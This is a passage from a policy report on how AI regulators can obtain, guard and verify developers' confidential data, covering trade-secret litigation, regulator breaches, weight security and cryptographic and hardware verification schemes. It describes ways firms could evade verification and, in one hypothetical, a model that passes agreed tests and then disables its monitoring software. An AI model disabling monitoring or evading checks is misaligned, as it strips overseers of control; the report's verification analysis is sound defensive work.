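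In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) thought the property claim was weak. A developer with a clever rule for filtering data can disclose that it filters data without disclosing the rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. He also doubted that anyone investing in such a young industry could reasonably have expected no regulation. But he saw two points in xAI's favour. California's argument that disclosure is simply a condition of doing business there is weaker for older models, because a company cannot choose to stay out of a market it entered in 2022. Disclosure to a regulator might also meet some of the public's needs with less harm to the company.

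On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalized, abstract pleading" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter competitively, but had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI lost more for lack of evidence than on a point of law. Companies can show a judge their secrets under seal, so xAI or another developer could do better by returning with a specific secret.

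xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The duty to publish remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a victory for xAI might not settle whether publishing a summary takes property.

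The free speech argument may matter more to other laws. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on it. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who filed a brief against xAI, warns that a broad ruling could endanger almost any disclosure law, though he expects California to win. The trade secret exemptions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act make it difficult to bring a property claim against those laws, but they don't protect the laws from a claim that the state is forcing a company to speak.

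### What a promise of secrecy costs

The same exemption may make those laws harder to change. Hattingh warned in his earlier article that a statute which always defers to trade secrets leads companies to expect such deference, and that courts may later treat the expectation as reasonable. An explicit promise is an even stronger basis for that expectation. Suppose an American AI law guarantees from 2027 that the government will never publish what developers file, and after a serious accident in 2031, Congress wants to make every developer's safety testing methods public. It can change the rule for new filings, as it did with pesticides in 1978. But to publish Orrin's filings from the previous four years, the government would probably have to pay what the secrets were worth. The payment might be small for old test scores but large for a testing method that Orrin still used and that rivals could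 adopt.

Drafters can avoid much of this by deciding what they may want to publish before any firm files data. A statute can forbid officials to leak any of Orrin's data while reserving the government's right to publish safety findings after notice and a hearing. It can promise permanent secrecy for weights and cluster plans, which the public has little need to read, but not for test results or incident reports. Musser recommends this clarity and a procedure for claiming compensation. Philip Morris got a whole Massachusetts statute struck down partly because the state had provided no way to pay compensation. The pesticide law, which sent disputes over payment to arbitration first, survived its court challenge.

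A government that doesn't promise confidentiality may still face a property claim. Musser notes that some scholars argue the government may not require a company to surrender its property as a condition of a licence. The Supreme Court strengthened that argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. The Court distinguished ordinary business, such as selling fruit, from selling dangerous pesticides, for which it regarded a permit as a benefit the government could attach conditions to. A court might put frontier models in either category, but a developer whose model had just failed a test for help with pathogens would find it harder to argue that selling the model was ordinary business.

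## How confidential data has escaped from regulators

Public access laws cover data that a government releases on purpose, but regulators have also lost data they meant to keep. Since 2016, intruders and insiders have taken files from bodies that oversee medicines, share trading, taxes and chemical weapons. No AI authority has publicly reported a breach, but these authorities are new, so nearly all the evidence on how Orrin's file might get out comes from older regulators.

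### Intrusions with proven theft

In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. It held the manufacturers' applications and its own correspondence about them. EMA found that the intruders had reached only one IT application, and it informed the companies whose documents they had opened. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna confirmed that the intruders had opened documents from their submissions, according to *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021).

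By mid-January some of the documents were online, including emails from November about the vaccines' evaluation. The dates mean that EMA discovered at least part of the theft within two months. The thieves had altered some of the emails in a way that EMA thought could undermine trust in vaccines. EMA hired a specialist company to help with the investigation and with strengthening its security.

Altered documents could do Orrin particular harm. A thief could change a few figures in its safety test report so that the model appeared to have failed, and Orrin might have to publish the real report to prove otherwise. The authority could reduce this risk by publishing a cryptographic commitment whenever it receives a file. The commitment is a short code computed from the file that does not reveal the contents and would not match an altered copy, so anyone could check that the version online was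 not the one Orrin had filed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, lost control of companies' unpublished earnings figures in 2016. Companies could send its filing system a test file before the real one, and some put their actual results in it. The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker took these files and passed them to traders, who traded before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million at the expense of investors on the other side of the trades.

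*Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach* (Kimpel, 2017) quotes a statement by the SEC's chairman that the agency found and fixed the software flaw in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that somebody might have traded on the data. Criminals could also trade on data stolen from an AI authority. For example, Orrin's plan to expand its main cluster next year would be worth money to anyone trading shares in its chip supplier.

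In March 2026, attackers stole data from a cloud account belonging to the European Commission, which can demand Orrin's documents under the AI Act. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded that the attackers got a key to the account through Trivy, a security scanner that criminals had tampered with. The Commission had received the compromised version as an ordinary software update. The attackers obtained the key on 19 March, the Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March, and an extortion group published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data on 28 March.

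The account served public websites for up to 71 clients, at least 29 of them EU bodies outside the Commission. Analysts have so far confirmed mainly names, email addresses and automated messages in the published data. The Commission said the attack had not affected its internal systems, and CERT-EU did not report the loss of any AI developer's files. The breach is therefore weak evidence about how the Commission guards confidential documents, which should not be stored on a public web server. It does show that an attacker can get in through an agency's own security tool.

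In late January 2026, an attacker used only an official's stolen credentials to enter a French national database of bank accounts. The breach exposed details of 1.2 million accounts before the authorities contained it in mid-February, according to American Banker's *1.2 million French bank accounts exposed in breach* (2026).

### Access without proof of copying

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 American banks. An intruder had access to its email from May 2023 to February 2025, according to S&P Global, and the OCC found out only because Microsoft noticed unusual activity. The OCC (2025) told banks that the intruder had used an account with administrator privileges, and that a contractor managed the email system. The emails contained highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition. When the OCC (2025) announced that it had notified Congress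 of the breach, its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

The OCC established which messages the intruder had opened. In April 2025 it was still checking whether any of the information had appeared on criminal marketplaces, and it had announced no evidence of resale or publication. It reset all its passwords and keys for the system and tightened its oversight of the contractor. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). A source told Banking Dive that Citi saw no need to stop because it did not usually send classified information by email.

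The OCC also ordered an outside review of BankNet, the portal through which many banks file confidential data. Ten months later, a researcher acting in good faith reported a flaw in the portal. The OCC (2026) said it fixed the flaw the next day and had found no sign that anyone else had used it to reach bank data. Either the review missed the flaw or a later change introduced it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a portal that held chemical plants' surveys of their hazardous chemicals, assessments of their weak points and site security plans. An intruder broke into a device on the system on 23 January 2024. CISA spotted the activity on 26 January and found no access beyond that device, according to a notice quoted by Security Affairs. But it could not rule out that the intruder had seen plants' files, and CISA (2024) warned the plants of this in a letter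 on 20 June.

The Record reports that CISA had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. This is probably why the break-in did so little apparent damage, even though the data was sensitive. CISA did not need to hold so much of it. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, so for six months CISA had been storing files it could no longer use for enforcement.

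Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, exposed firms' data without being attacked, when a new function in its reporting system made it possible for one firm to view another's reports. According to FIN-FSA's *Reporting release 23 December 2025* (2025), this lasted from 2.30 p.m. on 17 December until 8.45 the next morning, when staff withdrew the function. An AI authority that made the same mistake could show Orrin's computation total to Tessel's staff.

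### The attempt on the OPCW

In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, travelled to The Hague on diplomatic passports to break into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network, according to an indictment summarised in the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. They kept their equipment in the boot of a hired car parked beside the OPCW's grounds. Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April with help from its British counterparts, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The officers had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that was analysing chemical agents for the OPCW.

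No court has tested these charges. According to the indictment, data from the captured equipment showed that the team had also used it at a hotel in Lausanne, where officers broke into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official attending a conference. The GRU also published stolen medical records of about 250 athletes, and it altered some of the documents first, as the EMA thieves later did.

An international AI inspectorate would be an obvious target for the same methods. Its inspectors would travel constantly, and details of Orrin's training code would be easier to steal from an inspector's laptop in a hotel than from Orrin itself. The host country's intelligence service protected the OPCW, but few of the states that might host an AI inspectorate have a service as capable.

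### Insiders who had permission

Charles Littlejohn was a contractor at the American tax agency, the IRS, employed by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations* describes how he used broad searches to look up a senior official's tax returns while hiding his purpose. He then moved the files out by a route that avoided the agency's checks for large transfers. In 2019 he gave them to a news organisation, which published its first articles about them in September 2020. By then he had also taken the returns of thousands of the country's richest people, and a second news organisation used these for nearly 50 articles.

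The scale of the theft took years to emerge. When a judge sentenced Littlejohn to five years in prison in January 2024, prosecutors referred to thousands of returns. By February 2025 the IRS had notified 405,427 taxpayers, 89 per cent of them business entities, according to figures it gave the House Judiciary Committee (2025). It notified some of them only in a second round of letters that began in December 2024, more than four years after the last thefts.

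Littlejohn lost an appeal against his sentence in July 2026 (Tillman, 2026, *Trump tax leaker Littlejohn loses appeal of prison sentence*). Republicans in Congress proposed heavier penalties for leaks, and the IRS said it was tightening access to sensitive data (Leddy and Shaw, *Republicans Call for Harsher Data Leak Penalties; IRS Tightens Security*). In January 2026 the US Treasury ended all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen, worth $4.8 million a year, because the firm had failed to protect taxpayers' data (Treasury Department, *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton*). Booz Allen told FedScoop that it was surprised, since its help had led to Littlejohn's prosecution. Losing contracts gives an employer a reason to supervise its staff, which a prison sentence for one employee does not, but the incentive is weak when the penalty comes more than five years late.

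Insiders also disclosed the OPCW's files on the alleged chemical attack at Douma. The OPCW's inquiry into the disclosures identified two former inspectors only as A and B. Inspector A's team leader had told him not to contact outsiders, but he recruited university professors to help him study two cylinders found at the site. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but the OPCW found files on the drive classified as Highly Protected, its highest class. He also exchanged drafts through a personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it. Inspector B continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation.

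Both men refused to cooperate. The investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website that published it. The OPCW introduced compulsory confidentiality training and yearly staff declarations, and began comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations.

Supporters of the two inspectors regard them as whistleblowers, and Inspector A told officials he was happy that the information was public. An AI authority should expect similar leaks, because an official who believes that Orrin's model is dangerous, and that superiors are ignoring the evidence, may publish the safety test report whatever the penalty. A trusted way to raise concerns with an independent body would probably prevent more of these leaks than longer prison sentences would.

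### Why the cases give no breach rate

The cases differ widely in how long the loss went unnoticed and in how much anyone can prove about it.

| Case | Time until discovery | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2026 | Five days | Theft, followed by publication |
| Littlejohn and the IRS | About a year from the first leak to the first article | Theft, followed by publication |
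| Douma files | About nine months from A's first contact with the professors to publication | Disclosure to outsiders; source of publication unknown |
| OCC email | About 21 months | Intruder opened messages |
| CISA portal | Three days | Break-in; access to files possible |
| Finnish reporting system | About 18 hours | Firms could have seen each other's data |
| OPCW, 2018 | Stopped in progress | Attempt only |

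Orrin can't estimate from these cases how likely an authority is to lose its file. That would require knowing how many agencies hold comparable data and how many breaches they suffer, including unnoticed ones. Thieves reveal a breach when they publish what they took, but an intelligence service has good reason to keep quiet. The OCC might still not know about its intruder if Microsoft had not notified it. Agencies also have different duties to report breaches, and journalists write more about breaches involving vaccines or presidents than about those at a provincial regulator.

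The known cases are better evidence of how breaches happen than of how often, because the rate depends on how many agencies hold such data and how many breaches stay hidden. As a hypothetical example, ten known breaches in ten years would mean a rate of 0.5 per cent per agency per year if 200 agencies held such data and every breach came to light. If only 50 agencies held it and four in five breaches stayed hidden, the rate would be 10 per cent.

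### What an AI authority should do differently

If one authority stores the files of every frontier developer, an intruder could steal in one break-in what would otherwise take several. American finance groups made a similar argument after the OCC breach. They asked the government to collect only necessary data, leave sensitive data under companies' control and notify companies of breaches, according to SIFMA's *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*. SIFMA represents the securities industry, whose members would probably welcome less supervision anyway, but it supports its complaint about slow reform with specifics. A joint working group of industry and regulators recommended better data protection in 2022, and SIFMA cites the OCC breach as evidence that regulators had not followed the advice. It also cites an inspector general's finding that the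 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lacked controls to limit access to confidential supervisory information.

Using contractors gives more people access to confidential data. Littlejohn was a contractor, and another contractor ran the OCC's email. AI authorities are likely to depend on contractors more than these agencies do, because few officials can evaluate a frontier model, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do so. An authority should give each contractor access to one file for one task, and end that access when the task ends.

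Access logs also need to record more than who opened a file. Littlejohn's searches looked like legitimate work, so a reviewer would have had to compare them with his assignments to detect the misuse. The IRS, with millions of taxpayers, could not make that comparison every week, but an AI authority with a few dozen files could.

The OCC case shows that protecting only the original document is not enough. Even if an authority kept Orrin's memo on training methods in a locked room, its officials could summarise the memo in emails to one another, and an intruder who read those emails would get the main ideas. Staff who handle such files need a separate, encrypted system for discussing them. The authority should store the encryption keys apart from the data, as CISA did. It should also delete files when its power to use them ends, which CISA did not do.

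### Security levels for model weights

Measures adequate for reports would not be adequate for weights, because a thief who copies the weights has a working model. The size of the weights offers some protection. If Orrin's model had a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. The Commission's attackers took 92 gigabytes in at most six days, and at that pace they would have needed about two months to copy the weights, but the OCC's intruder had 21 months. Attackers can also copy much faster than this unless the holder limits how quickly data can leave the building, so an authority that holds weights should set such a limit.

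The usual scale for judging this protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. It defines five levels by the attackers that a system should be able to withstand:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. standard operations by leading state hacking agencies;
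5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

RAND's researchers did not prescribe one security level for every model. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied levels to capabilities and recommended level four for models that could fully automate AI research. Foreign intelligence services are among those most likely to steal Orrin's weights, so an authority that keeps a copy should reach at least level four, and level five for the most capable models. RAND's researchers thought defending weights against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

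No AI authority appears to have published an audit or other evidence that it meets level four. The AI Act does not specify a level, and the White House framework is still secret. American intelligence agencies may well have systems that are good enough, but developers have no public evidence to judge them by.

### The added risk of a second copy

Officials can fairly reply that developers lose data too. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's secrets about AI chips and data centres. According to Hartman (2026), the criminals who tampered with the Commission's security scanner also attacked the AI company Mercor as part of a wider campaign. Orrin's data would be at some risk even if no authority had asked for it, so the right measure is how much risk the authority's copy adds.

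Suppose Orrin has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the authority has a 3 per cent chance of losing its copy. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy escapes is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 7.9 per cent, so the second copy adds about 2.9 percentage points to the risk. It adds less if the same attack would work on both because they use the same flawed software. It could add much more if a determined attacker fails to break into Orrin and then finds the authority easier to enter.

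The same added risk costs far more for some items than for others. If losing the weights would cost Orrin $10 billion, the authority's copy adds an expected loss of about $285 million a year. For a test report worth $10 million, the expected loss is about $285,000 a year. A government could easily justify the smaller loss to see evidence about a dangerous model, but it would struggle to justify the larger one if its staff could run the same tests on Orrin's own machines.

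## Checking compliance without taking the secrets away

An authority usually needs only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether Orrin's training run stayed below a limit or whether its model passed a test. It can often get that answer while the evidence stays with Orrin, or on a machine whose contents neither side can read, so it has no copy to lose. The methods range from a locked room to a purpose-built data centre, and all of them still reveal some information.

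### Reading rooms and tests on the firm's premises

OPCW inspectors already read sensitive papers at the plants they inspect and leave them there, and an AI authority could do the same now. Orrin would put its training logs and its memo on methods in a room with no phones or network connection, and officials would take away only their conclusions and a few agreed notes. This would protect the logs better than the memo, because a reader would remember the memo's main ideas.

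The authority can also test the model on Orrin's machines, so the weights stay there. Its staff bring questions for the model to answer and leave with a score. Orrin can read the questions unless it switches off its logs, which the Commission can require in the EU.

A good score also doesn't prove that the model Orrin presented is the one it sells. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests repeating the tests through the public interface after release and comparing the results. It also raises the possibility of inspectors living on site with limited contact with their home country. This would restrict what inspectors could pass on during the posting, but they would still remember what they had seen after they left.

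### Bands and totals

A rule with a threshold rarely requires an exact figure. Orrin could report that its run took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, and a rival who saw this could misjudge Orrin's efficiency by a factor of up to ten. A band from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ would reduce the possible error to a factor of two. The wider band reveals less, but if the legislature moved the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶, the authority would have to ask Orrin again because the new threshold falls inside that band.

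Publishing only a national total can still reveal a developer's figure if the country has few developers. Suppose the authority publishes the combined computation of all the developers in the country. If Orrin and Tessel are the only two, Tessel can subtract its own figure and learn Orrin's. This would not work with ten developers, but few countries have ten companies that train frontier models.

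Reporting figures as bands or totals requires no new technology, but the authority has to trust the firm's underlying figures. A firm that had broken a limit would report a lower band.

### Commitments to training records

Cryptographic commitments make such a lie harder to sustain because they stop Orrin from rewriting its records after reporting. The short code computed from each record must reveal nothing about the record and must not match an altered version. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls these two properties hiding and binding.

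A rival may be able to guess a short record from its code. If Orrin committed only to its computation total, for example, the rival could compute the code for every plausible total until one matched. To prevent this, Orrin has to mix a long random number into the calculation and keep that number secret until it opens the record.

A check on a training run would go like this:

1. Orrin divides the run into short stretches. For each one it saves the state of the model before and after, and the data used in between.
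2. It computes a code for every record, combines these into a single code and sends that to the authority.
3. The authority then picks some of the records at random.
4. Orrin opens those records and shows that they fit the code it sent.
5. A checker reruns each chosen stretch and compares the result with the record.

*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training, assumes that the firm makes its commitment before the checker randomly picks which stretches of training to check. A firm that knew the picks in advance could do only those stretches honestly. The scheme also assumes that the firm keeps its evidence available. A law would have to treat a missing record as a false one, or Orrin could discard inconvenient records.

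*OVIG* offers no privacy for the data in a dispute, which would be a serious problem for Orrin. Each record contains a snapshot of the weights, so a record from the last day of training contains almost the finished model. The rerun therefore has to happen on Orrin's premises or inside protected hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses protected hardware to check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The hardware loads a block of the training, checks it against the recorded codes and returns only a pass or a fail.

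### How many records to check

If 1 per cent of Orrin's records are false and the authority checks 300 at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of picking a sound record, so the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. In general, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the share of records that are false and *n* is the number checked. The total number of records hardly matters, provided that it is much larger than the sample.

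| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Sampling therefore usually catches a firm that falsified much of its run, but it can easily miss something small. If a treaty banned any training on certain pathogen data, and Orrin had used such data in one record out of 10,000, 300 checks would almost certainly miss it.

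The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every false record it examines. If the checker noticed only half of them, the 95 per cent would fall to 78 per cent. False records are hard to recognise because chips introduce small numerical differences, so a rerun seldom matches the original exactly. The checker therefore has to accept a near match, and a firm can hide small changes within that tolerance.

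Baker and colleagues describe how a firm could cheat by joining genuine stretches from different training runs, so that only the joins are false. With four joins among 30,000 records, checking a sample of 300 would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding one. They propose running a test that needs little computation on every stretch, as well as a more demanding one on the sample.

The calculation also assumes that the committed records are complete. The authority can sample only what Orrin committed, so sampling would never find a secret training run that Orrin left out. One remedy is to compare the records with the total chip-hours available. Orrin's 50,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in sixty days, so if its records cover only 60 million, Orrin has to say what the chips were doing for the other 12 million.

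Hours are a rough measure of work, however. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may use anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its capacity, depending on the task and the software. A firm could therefore run a declared job efficiently, report it as inefficient, and use the remaining capacity for a secret run.

Another remedy is to record all the data traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that compute codes for this traffic. The authority receives only the codes and can later demand the traffic that produced some of them, for analysis in a secure facility. Optical splitters give Orrin a copy of the signal sent to the authority, so Orrin can check that it contains only codes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

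The device is still a design, and a firm might be able to smuggle data past it by using the slight variation that can occur in a model's answers from one run to the next. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could export a hidden model of 1,000 gigabytes in under three days. Firms can reduce this risk by making their systems' answers exactly repeatable, which some already do.

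### What replay and proof cost

The best demonstration so far comes from academic research rather than arms control. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system built to let other researchers trust published results. It records a fingerprint of the model at every update and replays 1 per cent of the updates. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected nearly every insertion, removal or swap of training data large enough to poison a model. It slowed training by at most 19 per cent in the large test runs on two chips.

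Those models are hundreds of times smaller than Orrin's. The checking program also runs on the trainer's own machine, and the security of the fast version depends on the trainer being unable to copy or alter its disguised code. That may be a reasonable assumption for a university laboratory, but it is much less safe for a state with professional codebreakers. The certificate can also leak information, because its holder can check whether a particular text was in the training data. Copyright holders would find that very useful, so Orrin would want only the authority to receive the certificate.

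With a zero-knowledge proof, Orrin would not have to open any records. It would send a mathematical proof that it had carried out a computation correctly, and the checker could verify it without seeing the data or the weights. The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, Orrin would need about 164 years to prove its sixty-day run on the same machines.

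The computation needed for proofs about a model's answers is falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list one vendor's figure of 53 tokens (fragments of words) a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At speeds like that, an authority could soon confirm that a firm serves customers the same model it submitted for testing.

### Agreed tests on hidden weights

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read. Phones use one to guard fingerprints and encryption keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) points out. For an AI test, Orrin and the authority first agree on a test program, and both read its code. The processor then signs a statement identifying the exact software it has loaded. If the statement matches the agreed program, Orrin releases the key to its encrypted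 weights and the authority releases the key to its encrypted questions. The program then runs the test and outputs only a signed score.

The program can also compute a code from the weights. The authority can compare this code with one from the model on sale to check whether Orrin submitted the same model.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals a little information, and repeated questions can reveal much more. Someone who knows that Orrin's total lies between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations could find it to within about 2 per cent with seven questions, each of which halves the remaining range. Orrin should therefore insist that the number of questions be limited. The weights are safe from this method, because extracting a 1,000-gigabyte model would take about eight trillion answers.

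The technology already works in ordinary use. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in such an environment and publishes which versions it has approved.

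The hardware has also improved. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) noted that Nvidia's H100 chip left its main memory and its direct links to other chips unprotected, a serious gap for a frontier model that has to be spread over many chips. The next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured performance with this protection on eight of the newer B200 chips. With a good configuration, it slowed a model's answers by 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

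### Why rival states may not trust the chips

Whoever hosts the test can open the machine it runs on. If the test runs at Orrin, the authority relies on the chip to stop Orrin from reading the questions or faking the score. If it runs at the authority, Orrin relies on the chip to protect its weights. Orrin's premises are the better choice, since a stolen set of questions is much easier to replace than a stolen model. But *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for certifying facts about large models on Intel and Nvidia hardware, does not consider physical attacks, which a hostile host would try.

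Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough for states that distrust each other. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 weaknesses found in Intel's and AMD's protective technologies in 2024. A weakness built into the hardware is usually permanent, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The country that designs or manufactures the chips could also have hidden a back door in them, so China would worry about American chips and the United States about Chinese ones.

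Scher and Thiergart take a similar view, calling secure testing in such environments "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but they are unsure whether existing hardware can resist a well-resourced state. Improvements since then have mostly increased speed and extended encryption to more of the machine, and they do little to protect against back doors or physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes the technology as needing research before regulators can depend on it.

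Checking compliance is easier for Orrin's own government, which can inspect the machine room, prosecute anyone who tampers with a chip and choose a supplier that both sides accept. A protected test could therefore be adequate between Orrin and its national authority, even if relying on the same test between the United States and China would be reckless.

### A data centre both sides trust

Rival states could instead build a small data centre for checking and guard it jointly. In the version Baker and colleagues outline, the authority supplies and operates the machines that process the weights, code and training records, so it knows the results are genuine. Orrin controls the space around the machines. It searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals, perhaps with a large metal cage, and limits outgoing data to an agreed number of bits.

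This approach needs a few trustworthy machines instead of millions, and the authority can buy them from suppliers it knows. But to rerun part of Orrin's training faithfully, the authority may need the same type of chip that Orrin used, which it may not trust. Imitating that chip in software could take around 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed. Keeping a second copy of the weights would also add a risk of theft, although building the centre on Orrin's own site would reduce it. A bribed guard could defeat the arrangement, but Orrin already runs that risk in its own data centres.

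No such centre appears to exist for AI. Scher and Thiergart estimated that rerunning parts of a training run in one was one to five years away. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nevertheless provides for reruns of declared work to confirm that chip operators have told the truth. An international body could hardly do that for commercial developers without a site that both sides considered safe.

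### What could start now

Both surveys conclude that the technical methods are mostly not ready. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority would need years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified. But they expected that states could cheat both the chips' own security features and external monitoring devices until research had advanced substantially.

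In the meantime, people can do some of the checking. Scher and Thiergart argue that wider access, such as physical inspection, can often replace missing technology, though it exposes more information. Baker and colleagues favour interviews and whistleblower programmes. These protect secrets because Orrin's engineers already know how it trained the model, so they can confirm or deny a declaration without revealing the method to anyone new. Officials would ask only a narrow set of agreed questions. This approach fails if the engineers are loyal enough to lie, or if Orrin has let only a few trusted people see the violation.

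### When the investigator does not know what to look for

A narrow check works only if someone has thought of the right question. Suppose Orrin's model passes all the agreed tests, then disables its monitoring software while a customer is using it. The cause could be the training data, the way Orrin rewarded the model, or a programming error. An investigator cannot write the whole test in advance because each step depends on the result of the last. Scher and Thiergart add that a thorough evaluation may require retraining the model or examining its internal workings, which is hard to specify in a program that both sides approve beforehand.

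Some questions also need a person's judgement. Only a biologist may be able to say whether an answer about a virus is dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can cover all computations that depend on an outside source, such as human judgement or an experiment, but shows that this limit doesn't apply if the source cryptographically signs each of its answers. The biologist could therefore sign a verdict on each answer about a virus, but would have to read those answers first.

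Baker and colleagues suggest widening access in stages. The authority would first ask for an explanation, then check the suspicious part of the run more intensively. If that failed, the tests could report more detail, and more people could gradually be allowed to examine the evidence directly, starting with Orrin's own staff. Inspectors would read the code only at the end. The scheme is sensible, but each stage takes time, and a firm with something to hide could spend months on the early ones. A law should therefore set deadlines and let the authority skip stages when the danger is urgent.

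An AI system might eventually do the broad search. It could follow clues as a human investigator does, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports a small test of a similar approach. A model inside a protected environment wrote an investigation report for the service's provider and blacked out some passages. The system disclosed the exact text to the user before sending it, and the report did not repeat the secret. One success doesn't show how often a model would miss a secret or be tricked into revealing one, and the method depends on the same protected hardware that rival states distrust.

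For now, an authority investigating a serious accident would still need the power to send people to read Orrin's code and its memo on methods. If the law allowed only yes-or-no tests, the authority could confirm that the model was dangerous without finding out why. Orrin can reasonably ask that the authority state its grounds, send as few people as possible and read everything on site.

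## Passing firms' data to other states and international bodies

If inspectors read Orrin's code after a serious accident, the national authority will hold their notes and probably a full test report. Governments whose citizens use the model will want to see both, and each will promise to keep them secret. Such promises have a long history in other fields. A 2026 dispute over British access to American models was their first public test in AI.

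### What a firm loses at the border

Suppose Orrin's authority sends the safety test report to Norland, an invented ally with an AI industry of its own. The statute allows the transfer, so the official who sends it breaks no law. If a Norland official then gives the report to a local developer, Orrin has little recourse. Courts in Orrin's home country will generally refuse to hear a case against Norland, since states are immune from each other's courts when they act as governments. Norland's courts apply Norland's law, which may protect only files that Norland collected itself. Orrin can ask its home government to complain, but that government may be reluctant to do so if it wants Norland's help with something else.

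Every recipient also adds a copy that could be lost. If 30 states each had a 1 per cent chance of losing the report in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). With three recipients, it would be about 3 per cent.

Norland can also benefit from the report without leaking anything. Its industry ministry may subsidise a competitor of Orrin, and its armed forces may want to know how the model finds flaws in software. Officials who read the report for a permitted purpose will still know its contents when they next advise the ministry or the armed forces. Chemical declarations carry the same risk, but they contain much less information than a report on a frontier model.

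### What Article 78(5) allows

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. The foreign regulator's country must also have concluded a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality".

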